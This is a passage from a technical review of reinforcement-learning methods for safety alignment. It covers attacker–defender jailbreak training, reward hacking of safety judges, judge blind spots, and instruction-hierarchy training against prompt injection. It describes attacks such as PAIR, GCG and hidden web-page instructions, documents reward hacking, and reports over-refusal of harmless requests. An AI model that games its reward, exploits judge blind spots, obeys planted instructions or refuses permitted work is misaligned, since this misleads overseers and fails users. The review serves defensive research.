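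How often a group contains both outcomes depends on the probability $p$ that the defender resists. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the chance for a group of $G$ independent responses as

$$P_{\text{mix}}=1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

With eight responses, this is 99 per cent at $p=0.5$, 57 per cent at $p=0.1$ and 8 per cent at $p=0.01$. Sampling 64 responses raises the last figure to 47 per cent but takes eight times as much compute. In practice, when Chen and colleagues applied plain GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 to reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, about half of the eight-response groups were entirely unsafe.

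The signal is also weaker in groups that contain both successes and failures but mostly one of them. For large groups the average size of an advantage is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which peaks when the defender's success rate $p$ is one half, as *Learning on the Job* (2025) points out. In another comparison of GRPO variants, *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's relative performance and the share of problems on which every response failed. This is weak evidence that the missing signal does harm, because a worse model will fail completely on more problems whatever made it worse.

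*DeShortcut-Align* recommends dropping such prompts because they use up computation without contributing to the update. A defender can safely drop prompts that the model always resists, but it would be strange to drop those that always break it, since these are the prompts an attacker is looking for.

Keeping those prompts in training and relying on exploration may not help either. Some versions of GRPO add a bonus for varied output, which still affects training when the advantages are zero. Chen and colleagues prove that if every response the model can reach is unsafe, the bonus only spreads probability more evenly over the unsafe responses. They observed this in training, where the rate of unsafe responses to hard prompts stayed high while the responses grew more diverse in meaning.

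Their own method, Beacon, adds a supervised term for each harmful prompt that raises the probability of a safe reference response, even when all the sampled responses are harmful. On WildJailbreak, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave harmful responses to 43.0 per cent of prompts before training, 34.5 after plain GRPO and 2.4 after Beacon. On StrongREJECT, plain GRPO raised the rate from 8.3 to 32.0 per cent, and Beacon reduced it to zero. Beacon also changes the reward, filters the responses and applies the KL penalty to benign prompts only, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reference responses alone. On HarmBench, plain GRPO left the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model slightly safer than Beacon did, with harmful response rates of 18.8 and 20.9 per cent. However, the model trained with plain GRPO also refused a quarter of the harmless requests in XSTest, while the one trained with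 Beacon refused almost none.

### Refusal by reward, then by example

A similar combination appears in the work of Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, where the prompts come from a trained attacker. The attacker is a 14-billion-parameter model that rewrites harmful requests. It sees no example jailbreaks and has to discover what works from its reward,

$$R_{\text{att}}=S_{\text{bypass}}\times I_{\text{intent}}$$

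The attacker's reward is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, both given by judges. The first is 0 if the defender refuses, and otherwise measures how specific and convincing its answer is. The second measures how far the answer fulfils the original request. Multiplying the scores keeps the attacker from being rewarded for turning a harmful request into an innocent one. A full answer to the innocent request might score 0.9 on the first and 0 on the second, which would give a reward of 0.9 if the scores were added but gives 0 when they are multiplied.

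Rewrites that succeed become training prompts for the defender, which is Llama 3.1 8B. It trains on about 800 of these confirmed attacks and about 800 plain harmful requests that it already refuses, with the reward

$$R_{\text{def}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if it complies}\\ 0.55+0.45\,Q & \text{if it refuses}\end{cases}$$

where $Q$ runs from 0 to 1 and combines a judge's scores for the quality of the refusal and for how well it redirects the user to something safe and useful.

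The floor of 0.55 keeps GRPO from discouraging clumsy refusals. Suppose that three of six responses comply and receive a reward of 0, while the other three refuse, with quality scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. If the reward for refusing were the quality score alone, the mean reward would be 0.27, and training would discourage the clumsiest refusal because its reward is below the mean. With the floor, the refusals receive 0.60, 0.78 and 1, which are all above the new mean of 0.40, so training makes all three more likely. The floor has no effect when all six responses comply. It also makes no difference when exactly one refuses, because dividing by the standard deviation gives that refusal an advantage of 2.24 whether its reward is 0.55 or 1.

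After this stage the defender refused 48 per cent of the confirmed attacks, up from none. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to near-zero signals, both for the attacks, where most responses comply, and for the plain requests, where most refuse. This explanation fits the attacks but fits the plain requests less well, because refusals of different quality earn different rewards and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even small differences. GRPO therefore does get a signal from the plain requests, but it concerns how to refuse, and the remaining failures were attacks that the defender didn't refuse at all.

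So they finish with supervised training. They sample many responses to each attack, using a high temperature for variety, and keep the best refusal. If none of the responses is a refusal, another model writes one. The defender then trains on these refusals, its own refusals of the plain requests, and ordinary helpful answers. The reinforcement learning therefore serves mainly to produce refusals for the supervised training.

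The trained defender was tested against five attack methods absent from training. Each answer was scored on StrongREJECT's scale from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a specific and convincing harmful one. The mean score fell from 0.479 to 0.272 after the first round of attack and defence, and to 0.115 after two more. The first round helped most against AutoDAN, whose score on the JailbreakBench requests fell from 0.51 to 0.13. It helped much less against the adaptive attack PAIR, whose score fell from 0.71 to 0.57, and the defender still refused only 11 per cent of the time. Scores for attacks translated into languages such as Zulu and Hmong rose slightly, from 0.04 to 0.12.

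Training the attacker seems to have helped. Running the same pipeline on stored PAIR attacks instead made the defender much better against PAIR but barely improved it against several other methods, and the mean score fell by 29 per cent, compared with 43 per cent with the trained attacker. One weakness of these tests is that StrongREJECT, which scored them, also supplied part of the reward. JailbreakBench's own judge gives some independent support. It found no successes among direct requests or stored attacks from PAIR and GCG (a method that uses a model's gradients to search for effective strings of tokens), but hand-written role-play templates had a success rate of 27.8 per cent.

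### Keeping refusal from becoming the answer to everything

The CHASE defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset, but this is limited evidence of its helpfulness because the helpful answers in its supervised training also came from Alpaca. On XSTest it answered only 44 per cent of the harmless requests, whereas Liu and colleagues had measured 92 per cent for the same Llama model before any such training. The defender answered 8 per cent of harmless questions set in games or fiction. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and reasoning, fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

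Markasserithodi and colleagues deliberately left benign prompts out of the GRPO stage. Their first reason was that the base model already answers such prompts well, so its responses would earn nearly equal rewards and teach it little. That is true at the start of training. But once the model begins to refuse harmless requests, a group of six responses to such a request may contain one refusal, which would get an advantage of −2.24. Leaving out benign prompts therefore removes a training signal that would appear when over-refusal begins.

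Their second reason was that they train only a small adapter and leave the original weights frozen, which should preserve helpfulness. However, the adapter is active on every prompt and can change any answer. They also defend the outcome by arguing that most jailbreaks use fiction, so a model that refuses more fictional prompts loses something but blocks the most common route of attack. A developer might accept that trade for a narrow application. In a general assistant, it means that the model has learned to recognise the fictional framing rather than the request, as they more or less concede in the limitations section. No published run adds benign prompts to the GRPO stage while holding everything else fixed, so their omission is a likely but unproven cause of the over-refusal.

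The closest experiment is in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, by Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025). In early runs, they trained a model only on harmful prompts and rewarded safe answers. The reward soon reached its maximum, the responses got shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. A safety judge gives the highest score to a refusal, an irrelevant remark or an empty response, so the model could earn the full reward without doing anything harder.

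Their method, TARS, is designed to prevent this collapse. It starts from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and no training in reasoning. The model first receives supervised training on about 3,600 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 reasons about a harmful prompt and then answers it. The examples need not be perfectly safe. Kim and colleagues stop this training early and use a low learning rate so that the model keeps giving varied responses for GRPO to compare. When they trained the model more heavily at this stage, it explored less during reinforcement learning and ended up with a worse balance between safety and refusal.

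The second stage assembles 2,000 prompts. The harmful ones include attacks generated against the model itself. The harmless ones are partly ordinary instructions and partly ambiguous requests, which look harmful and are not. In the third stage GRPO samples eight responses to each prompt and rewards each with

$$r=r_f\times\begin{cases}r_s & \text{for a harmful prompt}\\ r_n & \text{for a harmless or ambiguous prompt}\end{cases}$$

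The format reward $r_f$ is 1 if the response contains properly marked reasoning and 0 otherwise. For the safety reward $r_s$, OpenAI's moderation service scores the final answer for hate, violence and other kinds of harm. If the highest score is below 0.1, $r_s$ is 1, and otherwise it is 1 minus that score. For example, an answer whose highest score is 0.3 earns 0.7. The task reward $r_n$ is the score from a general reward model called GRM, mapped to the range from 0 to 1. Refusing every prompt still earns a high reward on the harmful ones, but it now loses reward on all the others.

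Kim and colleagues also tried GRM as the single reward for every prompt. They prefer the split reward, though its advantage is modest. Both versions gave nearly the same trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests, but the split reward let a developer move further towards safety by varying the proportion of harmful prompts from 10 to 90 per cent. Adding the ambiguous prompts made a clearer difference, reducing refusals at about the same level of safety.

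To test whether reasoning helps, the researchers trained a second model on the same prompts and rewards but without reasoning at either stage. TARS gave a better trade-off at every mixture. The tests are fairly demanding because three of the four attacks, including PAIR and GCG, adapted to each defender. The researchers aimed GCG at the start of the reasoning, where they expected it to do the most damage. It often disrupted the format, and 31 per cent of the TARS model's responses never marked the end of their reasoning. Even so, the model resisted the attack 84 per cent of the time in those cases and 93 per cent when the format stayed intact. A model that had learned to reason only from supervised examples resisted 79 and 83 per cent of the time, respectively.

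Reasoning alone is therefore not enough, and whether reasoning or reinforcement learning matters more depends on the attack. Supervised training with reasoning defended better than reinforcement learning without reasoning against GCG, but worse against PAIR. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the reasoning's content from that of the extra computation a longer response allows. One hint that the content matters is that the model reasons for about 290 tokens on requests for hate speech and 457 on requests for professional advice, where the right answer is less obvious. These results all come from one very small model.

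### Comparing two responses instead of scoring one

CHASE and TARS both use a judge that gives an absolute score. Paulus and colleagues argue that language models are bad at giving such scores consistently and better at comparing two responses. Their method, AdvGame, bases the whole contest between attacker and defender on such comparisons.

The attacker and defender are separate models that train at the same time. The attacker receives a seed request, harmful or benign, and writes two versions of it that should keep its meaning. The defender writes two responses to each version. If the seed was harmful, the judge picks the response that better deflects it, meaning that it offers safe information on a related subject. If the seed was benign, the judge picks the more helpful response. The judge then compares the attacker's two versions by the responses they drew. For a harmful seed, the version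 that drew more compliance wins, and for a benign seed, the one that drew more deflection wins. The game is therefore not zero-sum, and the attacker no longer gains from gibberish, which is neither compliance nor a good deflection.

A comparison produces a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ but no number to put into GRPO. Paulus and colleagues use a different loss, direct preference optimisation (DPO), on each pair:

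$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The loss falls when the policy raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, measured against the reference model. The policy and the reference model start out identical, which gives a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's lowers the loss to 0.63. Since one response always wins, a pair of harmful responses still produces an update, whereas GRPO with a 0-or-1 reward would produce none. But the update may only favour the less harmful response, so it does not guarantee a move towards safety, whereas a safe reference response does.

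The table gives results before and after training, as percentages. GPT-4o, which was not used in the training, judged the static attacks. Rates for static attacks are calculated over prompts, and rates for PAIR and GCG are calculated over HarmBench tasks, with the attack adapted to each model.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench (static) | 31.6 → 4.7 | 25.0 → 7.4 |
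| Attack success, WildJailbreak (static) | 69.6 → 8.5 | 58.6 → 6.4 |
| Attack success, DAN (static) | 36.3 → 10.3 | 49.3 → 42.0 |
| Attack success, PAIR (adaptive) | 45.0 → 7.2 | 42.5 → 9.1 |
| Attack success, GCG (adaptive) | 61.6 → 25.3 | 42.8 → 24.4 |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 100.0 → 94.4 | 98.8 → 69.9 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 82.4 → 81.2 | 84.4 → 88.0 |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 71.8 → 71.8 | 69.3 → 69.1 |
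| Helpfulness, AlpacaEval 2 | 29.9 → 27.6 | 29.9 → 32.8 |
| Helpfulness, Arena-Hard | 55.5 → 61.3 | 33.6 → 41.0 |

Qwen's results are strong, and the gains against PAIR matter more than those on the fixed lists. In the same tests, PAIR still broke the released Self-RedTeam version of the model on 37.2 per cent of tasks. Llama's results are more mixed. Its resistance to DAN hardly improved, and after training it refused three in ten of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, well beyond the slight loss of compliance the paper describes. GCG still worked on about a quarter of the tasks for both models. Paulus and colleagues trained only against readable prompts and think other defences should handle strings like GCG's.

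They also changed one ingredient at a time on Qwen. When the judge gave each response its own score and the higher score won, attack success rose from 4.7 to 14.1 per cent on HarmBench and from 8.5 to 30.8 on WildJailbreak, and the Arena-Hard score fell from 61.3 to 56.3. During training, the rewards under that judge had looked better than under the comparing one. A rising reward together with worse results on outside tests is the usual symptom of reward hacking, in which a model learns to please the scorer without doing the task. (The two curves came from different judges, so nobody should read much into the gap between them.)

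The source of the training responses mattered more than comparison. They normally come from a running average of the defender's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes. When they came from the current weights, attack success on WildJailbreak rose to 49.5 per cent. Using a fixed attacker that had learned the required format but nothing about jailbreaking had a smaller effect, with attack success at 16.6 per cent on WildJailbreak and almost unchanged on HarmBench. Wen and colleagues had found better resistance with a frozen attacker, but theirs had learned to attack before they froze it.

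### Where the remaining harm goes

These experiments infer reward hacking from its results. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tracked a judge's mistakes directly during training. Jev is a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Because it is cheap, a developer may let it decide the clear cases and send only the uncertain ones to a stronger judge. The study counted a case as clear when Jev gave its verdict a probability of at least 93 per cent. The stronger judge therefore never checks a harmful response that Jev passes with that much confidence.

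Before any training, Jev confidently rated as harmless 30 of the 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, or 11.2 per cent. It never confidently rated a harmless response as harmful, so all its confident errors favoured an attacker. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 missed about as many harmful responses, and each missed roughly half of Jev's 30. If the errors of Jev and Llama Guard 3 were independent, they would have had about three in common. This makes it less reassuring to check one judge's work with another, as Liu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues did for Self-RedTeam, because both judges may miss the same harmful response.

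Lee and colleagues then used Jev to train Llama and Qwen models with GRPO, with 1 minus the probability of harm as the reward on harmful prompts. They tracked the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed and its share of all remaining harm. The amount can fall while the share rises. In an invented example, a model gives 100 harmful responses, of which the judge catches 89 and misses 11. If training cuts the caught responses to 5 and the missed ones to 4, the missed share rises from 11 to 44 per cent, even though total harmful responses fall from 100 to 9. In the actual training, the amount of missed harm fell in every run, clearly in seven of them, and its share of the remaining harm rose in most of the 11 runs.

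The fall in missed harm is perhaps surprising. A likely reason for it is that the reward was a probability. A harmful response that Jev rates 5 per cent likely to be harmful still gets a slightly lower reward than a refusal rated at 0.1 per cent, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the difference. Lee and colleagues removed this gradation in two Llama runs by giving a reward of 1 to any response rated below 50 per cent and 0 to the rest. Missed harm rose in both runs. It also rose clearly in one of two further runs that used WildGuard's probabilities as the reward, according to one of the two reference judges.

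Those reference judges limit the whole study because they are language models too. People who examined a sample of responses from late in training found ten harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed, and no other judge the researchers tried, including frontier models, caught more than one of them. The reported decline in missed harm therefore covers only harm that a reference judge can detect. An imperfect judge can still be useful, though. Training on Jev, with an added reward for helpfulness, cut Llama's attack success rate on 300 fixed HarmBench requests from 28.7 per cent to at most 3.3 per cent.

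Other kinds of optimisation also find such weaknesses. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that automatically revised another model's instructions. The judge favoured certain keywords, and the revised instructions made the model open every explanation with a stock passage full of them, which raised the score but added no content. The developers had tuned the judge until it agreed with people on 80 per cent of a small sample, but agreement on the full collection was 51.9 per cent.

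### Repairing the judge

If training will find a judge's mistakes anyway, a developer can look for them first. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use reinforcement learning for the search. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write bad responses that a target reward model $R_1$ overrates. It needs some independent sign that a response is bad, and takes this from a second reward model $R_2$:

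$$R_{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases}R_1-\lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1>T\\ R_1-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T$ is the average score of ordinary responses to the same prompt, and the constant $C$ is large enough that the policy never gains by scoring below $T$. With scores in standard deviations and $\lambda=10$, a response that both models score one deviation above average gets a reward of $1-10=-9$. If $R_2$ instead scores it two deviations below average, the reward is $1+20=21$. Training therefore pushes the policy toward responses that the target scores highly and the other model scores very low.

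It found responses that three leading reward models overrated. Human annotators confirmed that the overrated response was the worse of a pair in 100 per cent of cases for one model, 83 per cent for another and 79 per cent for the third. One model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to text with gibberish in the middle, and the largest, with 340 billion parameters, to text without punctuation. Llama 405B, used in place of the annotators, sometimes misjudged the responses too, and confirmed only 24 per cent of cases for the second reward model.

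Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these responses to the reward model's training data, each paired with a better ordinary response, and retrained it. After two rounds the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained with the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell, but this took about three times the usual computation. The experiments tested for reward hacking on general requests, and nobody tried to jailbreak the resulting policies. There is little reason to assume they would resist jailbreaks better, since the repaired reward model scored 85.1 per cent on the safety part of a standard benchmark, against 85.4 for the ordinary one. The search also misses any response that both reward models overrate, and the overlap Lee and colleagues found among safety judges suggests this could happen often.

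Another approach takes less compute because it damages existing text instead of training an attacking policy. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, start from the rule that a spoiled response should never outscore the original. They swap characters and words, insert unrelated sentences, or choose token replacements using the model's gradients, and penalise the reward model whenever the score goes up. To test the result, they edited each rejected response up to 512 times, until it outscored the better one. Training cut the success rate of character and word edits from 93 to 63 per cent and nearly tripled the average number of edits needed. When another language model proposed natural-sounding replacements, the attack still worked 97 per cent of the time. Defences also carried over poorly from one kind of attack to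 another, so the best results came from training on several at once.

Tamber and colleagues also used the hardened reward models for RLHF. The resulting policies drifted less from the reference model, and a judge slightly preferred their answers. In one comparison, the preference was 46 per cent to 40 per cent, with the rest tied. The prompts were ordinary chat requests, so this work, like Adv-RM, shows a reduction in reward hacking but does not test resistance to jailbreaks.

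*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts on which the policy and the reward model fail together. A model called the Safety Mentor combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a harmful request, and writes one harmful and one safe response to it. The policy answers the request, a judge rates the answer for harm, and the reward model scores the answer and the two prepared responses. If the policy's answer is harmful and the reward model gives it a low score, ordinary reinforcement learning can correct the policy, but if the reward model scores it highly, more training will only strengthen the fault. The search favours components that have produced failures before.

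Liang and colleagues first retrain the reward model on harmful responses that it had scored too highly, then use it to train the policy on prompts that had drawn unsafe responses from it. Both steps also use general data and examples meant to prevent over-refusal. On a test set of adversarial requests, the repaired reward model ranked the right response higher 94.8 per cent of the time, up from 78.7. The policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave completely safe responses to 95 per cent of HarmBench prompts, compared with 75 before the repair and 88 after the same procedure with a larger general safety dataset. Wrong refusals on XSTest rose from 7 to 10 per cent.

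When the researchers trained the policy on 3,000 of their prompts with the original reward model, it reached 86 per cent on HarmBench. With both repairs to the reward model, it reached 91 per cent from only 2,000 samples. The two runs were not designed to be compared, but they suggest that repairing the reward model improved the policy beyond what the prompts alone achieved.

HarmBench is a fixed list, so a second search against the repaired system is the more interesting test. The share of attempts that exposed a weakness fell from 63.5 to 4.3 per cent. This search could adjust to the new model, but only by recombining the same topics, personas, goals and tactics in single messages, and Liang and colleagues did not design the method to stop attacks like GCG's. The method also still relies on a judge to detect harmful answers, so any that the judge classifies as safe never enter the repair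 data. In a check of 100 responses, three security researchers agreed with every "safe" verdict, but the responses judged safe were all explicit refusals, which are easy to classify.

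## Rewards checked by code: training a model to rank its instructions

The methods in the previous section all rely on a learned judge to recognise a harmful answer, but some rules don't need one. A few lines of Python can check whether a response contains a particular four-digit PIN, and they give the same result every time. Few safety questions are that simple to check. OpenAI has tried training a model on tasks that code can check, in which the model must decide whose instruction to follow, hoping that the skill carries over to questions that code can't check.

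### Privileges for instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) attributed both prompt injections and jailbreaks to models giving the same priority to text from a developer, a user and a web page. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. As a remedy, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and both above text from tools.

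A model should follow a lower-priority instruction that is compatible with those above it, such as a user's request that a car dealer's chatbot speak Spanish. If the instruction conflicts with those above it, such as a request to sell a car for a dollar, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it has no other way to proceed. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority one.

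The training combined supervised fine-tuning with RLHF. Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63 per cent. The researchers deliberately left jailbreaks out of the new training data, and resistance to them still improved by more than 30 per cent. The model did worse on two tests of over-refusal, one of which uses harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

### The rule, and a gap in it

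IH-Challenge, the dataset that Guo and colleagues built at OpenAI, uses four levels of priority: system, developer, user and tool. Their rule treats an instruction as the set of responses that would satisfy it. Write $O_i$ for the responses that obey the $i$-th role, counting down from the top, and $F_i$ for those still permitted once the model has taken that role into account. At the start nothing is ruled out, so $F_0$ contains every response the model could give. After that,

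$$F_i=\begin{cases}F_{i-1}\cap O_i & \text{if some response lies in both sets}\\ F_{i-1} & \text{if none does}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message forbids the model to reveal the PIN 1234. $O_1$ is then the set of responses that omit 1234, and $F_1$ is the same set. If the user asks for the PIN, $O_2$ is the set of responses that contain it. $F_1$ and $O_2$ have no responses in common, so $F_2$ equals $F_1$ and the request has no effect. If the user instead asks for a reply in Spanish, the permitted set shrinks to Spanish replies that omit the PIN. The user can't lift the ban by saying it has lapsed, because only the system message determines $O_1$.

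A user might ask for the PIN and want the reply in Spanish. The formula has one set of instructions per role, so if it is taken literally, the conflict over the PIN would also cancel the request for Spanish. It makes more sense to apply the rule to each instruction separately, so that the model declines to give the PIN but does so in Spanish.

The rule has a more serious gap when applied to agents. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains a hidden instruction to write in French. A French summary satisfies both instructions, so the intersection is not empty and the rule as written requires the model to obey the page. Even an instruction to email the summary to a stranger is compatible with the user's request. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by training the model to ignore every instruction in a tool's output, including any that might have been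 useful.

Models resist compatible injections least. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations and counted it as a failure if the model obeyed any order planted in a tool's output, whether or not the user's task remained possible. On average, models followed the system message over the user in 84.6 per cent of tests, and the user over the tool in 69.6 per cent. In the tool tests, they resisted orders to disclose information 80.3 per cent of the time, but resisted orders to change the format or language of the answer only 49.8 per cent of the time. Models that had learned a compatibility rule would behave this way, but so would models that treat a change of language as harmless. The weakness is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 4.6 passed every tool test.

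### Tasks that a program can grade

Guo and colleagues designed their tasks on three principles. One is that the underlying task should be easy. If the system message sets a hard puzzle, the model may fail only because it is bad at puzzles, and the reward will then train puzzle-solving. The task also has to stay easy under attack, because an attacker looking for failures could turn a small counting exercise into one with thousands of words.

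The designers wanted a Python program to be able to grade every response, so they let the attacker write only the low-priority message. The correct behaviour then depends only on the high-priority instruction, which they fix in advance, so the grader stays valid whatever the attacker writes. They left out jailbreaks, which no program can grade objectively. They wanted to avoid judges' errors, of which they give two examples. In one, the system message asked for a sentiment label in lower case and a lower-priority message asked for a capital letter. The defender correctly answered in lower case, but the judge declared the attacker the winner. They report no error rate, so we can't tell how common such errors are.

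Code has its own limits, because it applies exactly the rule that someone wrote. In the PIN task only the exact four digits count as a leak, so a response that spelled them out in words would earn full marks. (Tasks named "partial-pin" and "partial-password" presumably cover some of these cases.)

The remaining principle is that no shortcut should earn a high reward across the whole dataset. The obvious shortcut is to refuse, which earns more reward in some of the four families of tasks than in others.

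| Family | What the defender must do | Does a plain refusal pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-constraint | Obey one rule, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a given word | Often |
| Multi-constraint | Obey two to six such rules at once | Less often |
| Input-conditioned | Find or classify something in the next message and report it in a strict format | No |
| Anti-over-refusal | Answer a harmless request that looks forbidden | No |

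In one task designed to discourage over-refusal, the system message tells the defender to protect a secret PIN, and the user wants a dummy PIN for testing. The attacker rewrites the user's request so that it sounds like an attempt to get the secret. The defender has to recognize that the request is still harmless and supply a made-up number.

### The training loop

1. Before training, a language model writes task skeletons. Each has the high-priority messages, an empty slot for the low-priority one, a grader, and some sample responses that should pass or fail. The designers discard any task whose grader misjudges the samples and review the rest by hand.
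2. During training, an attacker model fills the slot. Its weights are frozen and it has no safety guardrails. It proposes a message, tries it on the current defender, reads the grader's verdict and revises the message, until it stops or uses up its budget of trials.
3. The defender writes several responses to the attacker's final message.
4. The Python grader scores each response.
5. A policy-gradient update makes the successful responses more likely. The training also mixes in ordinary tasks, such as writing and using tools, to preserve general ability.

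The attacks get harder as training goes on, even though the attacker isn't trained, because it keeps revising them until one works on the current defender. This also helps GRPO, which gets no signal from a prompt once the defender always resists it. But a frozen attacker can find only what its instructions and budget allow, so the designers tell it to explore several strategies. Guo and colleagues propose training both models together as a next step. They suspect that rewards checked by code may then be essential, since with a softer reward both models could drift away from robustness. OpenAI later built larger environments on this design for GPT-Red.

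### Gains and costs

Training GPT-5-Mini this way raised its average robustness over 16 benchmarks from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, cutting failures by almost two thirds. In conversations that human testers had written against earlier OpenAI models, the score for conflicts between developer and user rose from 0.83 to 0.95, but the score for those between system and developer stayed at 0.86. Human testers who revised their attacks could still sometimes break the trained model, as could an attacker model trained against it.

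With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent. On OpenAI's internal test of prompt injections against agents, the score rose from 0.44 to a perfect 1.00. That test uses a fixed set of attacks, however. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, the score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91.

After this training, the model did worse in ordinary conversation. Its win rate against o1 on questions typical of ChatGPT's users dropped from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score designed to reflect users' preferences dropped from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), lists both figures under the heading "No capability regressions". The heading fits the science and mathematics scores, which hardly changed, but not these two.

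Guo and colleagues also trained the model on fewer families of tasks. Higher scores are better in every column, so a high over-refusal score means the model rarely refuses harmless requests.

| Families used in training | Robustness | Over-refusal score | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| All except anti-over-refusal | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
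| Multi-constraint and input-conditioned only | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

Without the anti-over-refusal tasks, the model scores slightly better on robustness and safety, but 12 points lower on over-refusal and 16 points lower on helpfulness with safety-related requests.

The last row is more surprising, because dropping both the anti-over-refusal and single-constraint tasks did much less damage than dropping the anti-over-refusal tasks alone. A likely reason is that many single-constraint tasks reward a plain refusal, while input-conditioned tasks never do. If so, over-refusal comes largely from tasks that reward refusal, and the anti-over-refusal tasks compensate for them.

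### Why the training carries over to safety

Guo and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why practice with PINs and banned words might make a model safer on questions about crime or self-harm. They suggest that when a user's dangerous request conflicts with a safety policy in the system message, the model faces another conflict between instructions of different priority. It then only has to apply the policy more reliably, using what it already knows about which requests the policy covers. Consistent with this, adding the policy made the trained model substantially safer and left its helpfulness largely intact. But GPT-5-Mini had already been through OpenAI's safety training, so the result is only weak evidence of what the new tasks could do alone.

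In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative test, using models from outside OpenAI. They took about 7,200 tasks with checkable rules on format, length and keywords, and had Claude rewrite half of the user prompts to conflict with the system message. They then used GRPO to train reasoning models to think about the system message and user prompt before answering. None of the training tasks concerned safety, but the researchers tested the trained models with safety rules in the system message.

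Training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 64 to 41 per cent, with the same system message used before and after training. The share of successful injections on Tensor Trust fell from 49 to 33 per cent. The trained model still answered 97.6 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 99.2 per cent.

In control runs, Zheng and colleagues trained a model only on tasks without conflicting instructions. WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded 58 per cent of the time, so most of the gain came from training on conflicts. When they assigned rewards at random, Tensor Trust injections succeeded 61 per cent of the time, more often than before training, so correct rewards matter too. Training without the reasoning step lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks further, to 28 per cent, but the model then refused more than a fifth of the harmless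 requests, which suggests that reasoning helps it tell real conflicts from apparent ones.

The carry-over does not require reinforcement learning. With a small adapter trained on the same tasks by supervised learning, the model resisted Tensor Trust injections about as well, and 31 per cent of them succeeded. However, its score on a mathematics test dropped from about 93 to 86 per cent, while reinforcement learning left that score intact.

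In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples further from realistic use. Each of the 9,544 examples pairs two text-processing instructions that take each other as input. For instance, the system message is an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's message is an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. Running both instructions as Python code produces the right response and the wrong one, and DPO trains the model to prefer the right one. IH-Challenge contains no conflicts of this kind, in which each party sets a whole task. On benchmarks covering rule-following, safety and injections through tools, the training raised performance under conflict, measured as a percentage of performance without conflict, by 34 points for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5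 and by 19 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learns to treat the higher instruction as a function and the lower one as data.

The evidence supports part of the explanation, since practice in resolving conflicts improves safety even when none of it concerns safety. It is more doubtful that the models have learned a general concept of priority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) labels instructions with numerical privileges and finds that changing the numbers affects current models' behavior even when the order stays the same. The training also carries over to safety only partly. The trained Qwen3 still failed on two fifths of the WildJailbreak attacks, and one small model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, became more vulnerable to injections. Neither Zheng's team nor Chen's tested attacks that adapt to the trained model.

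### Checking actions against the user's task

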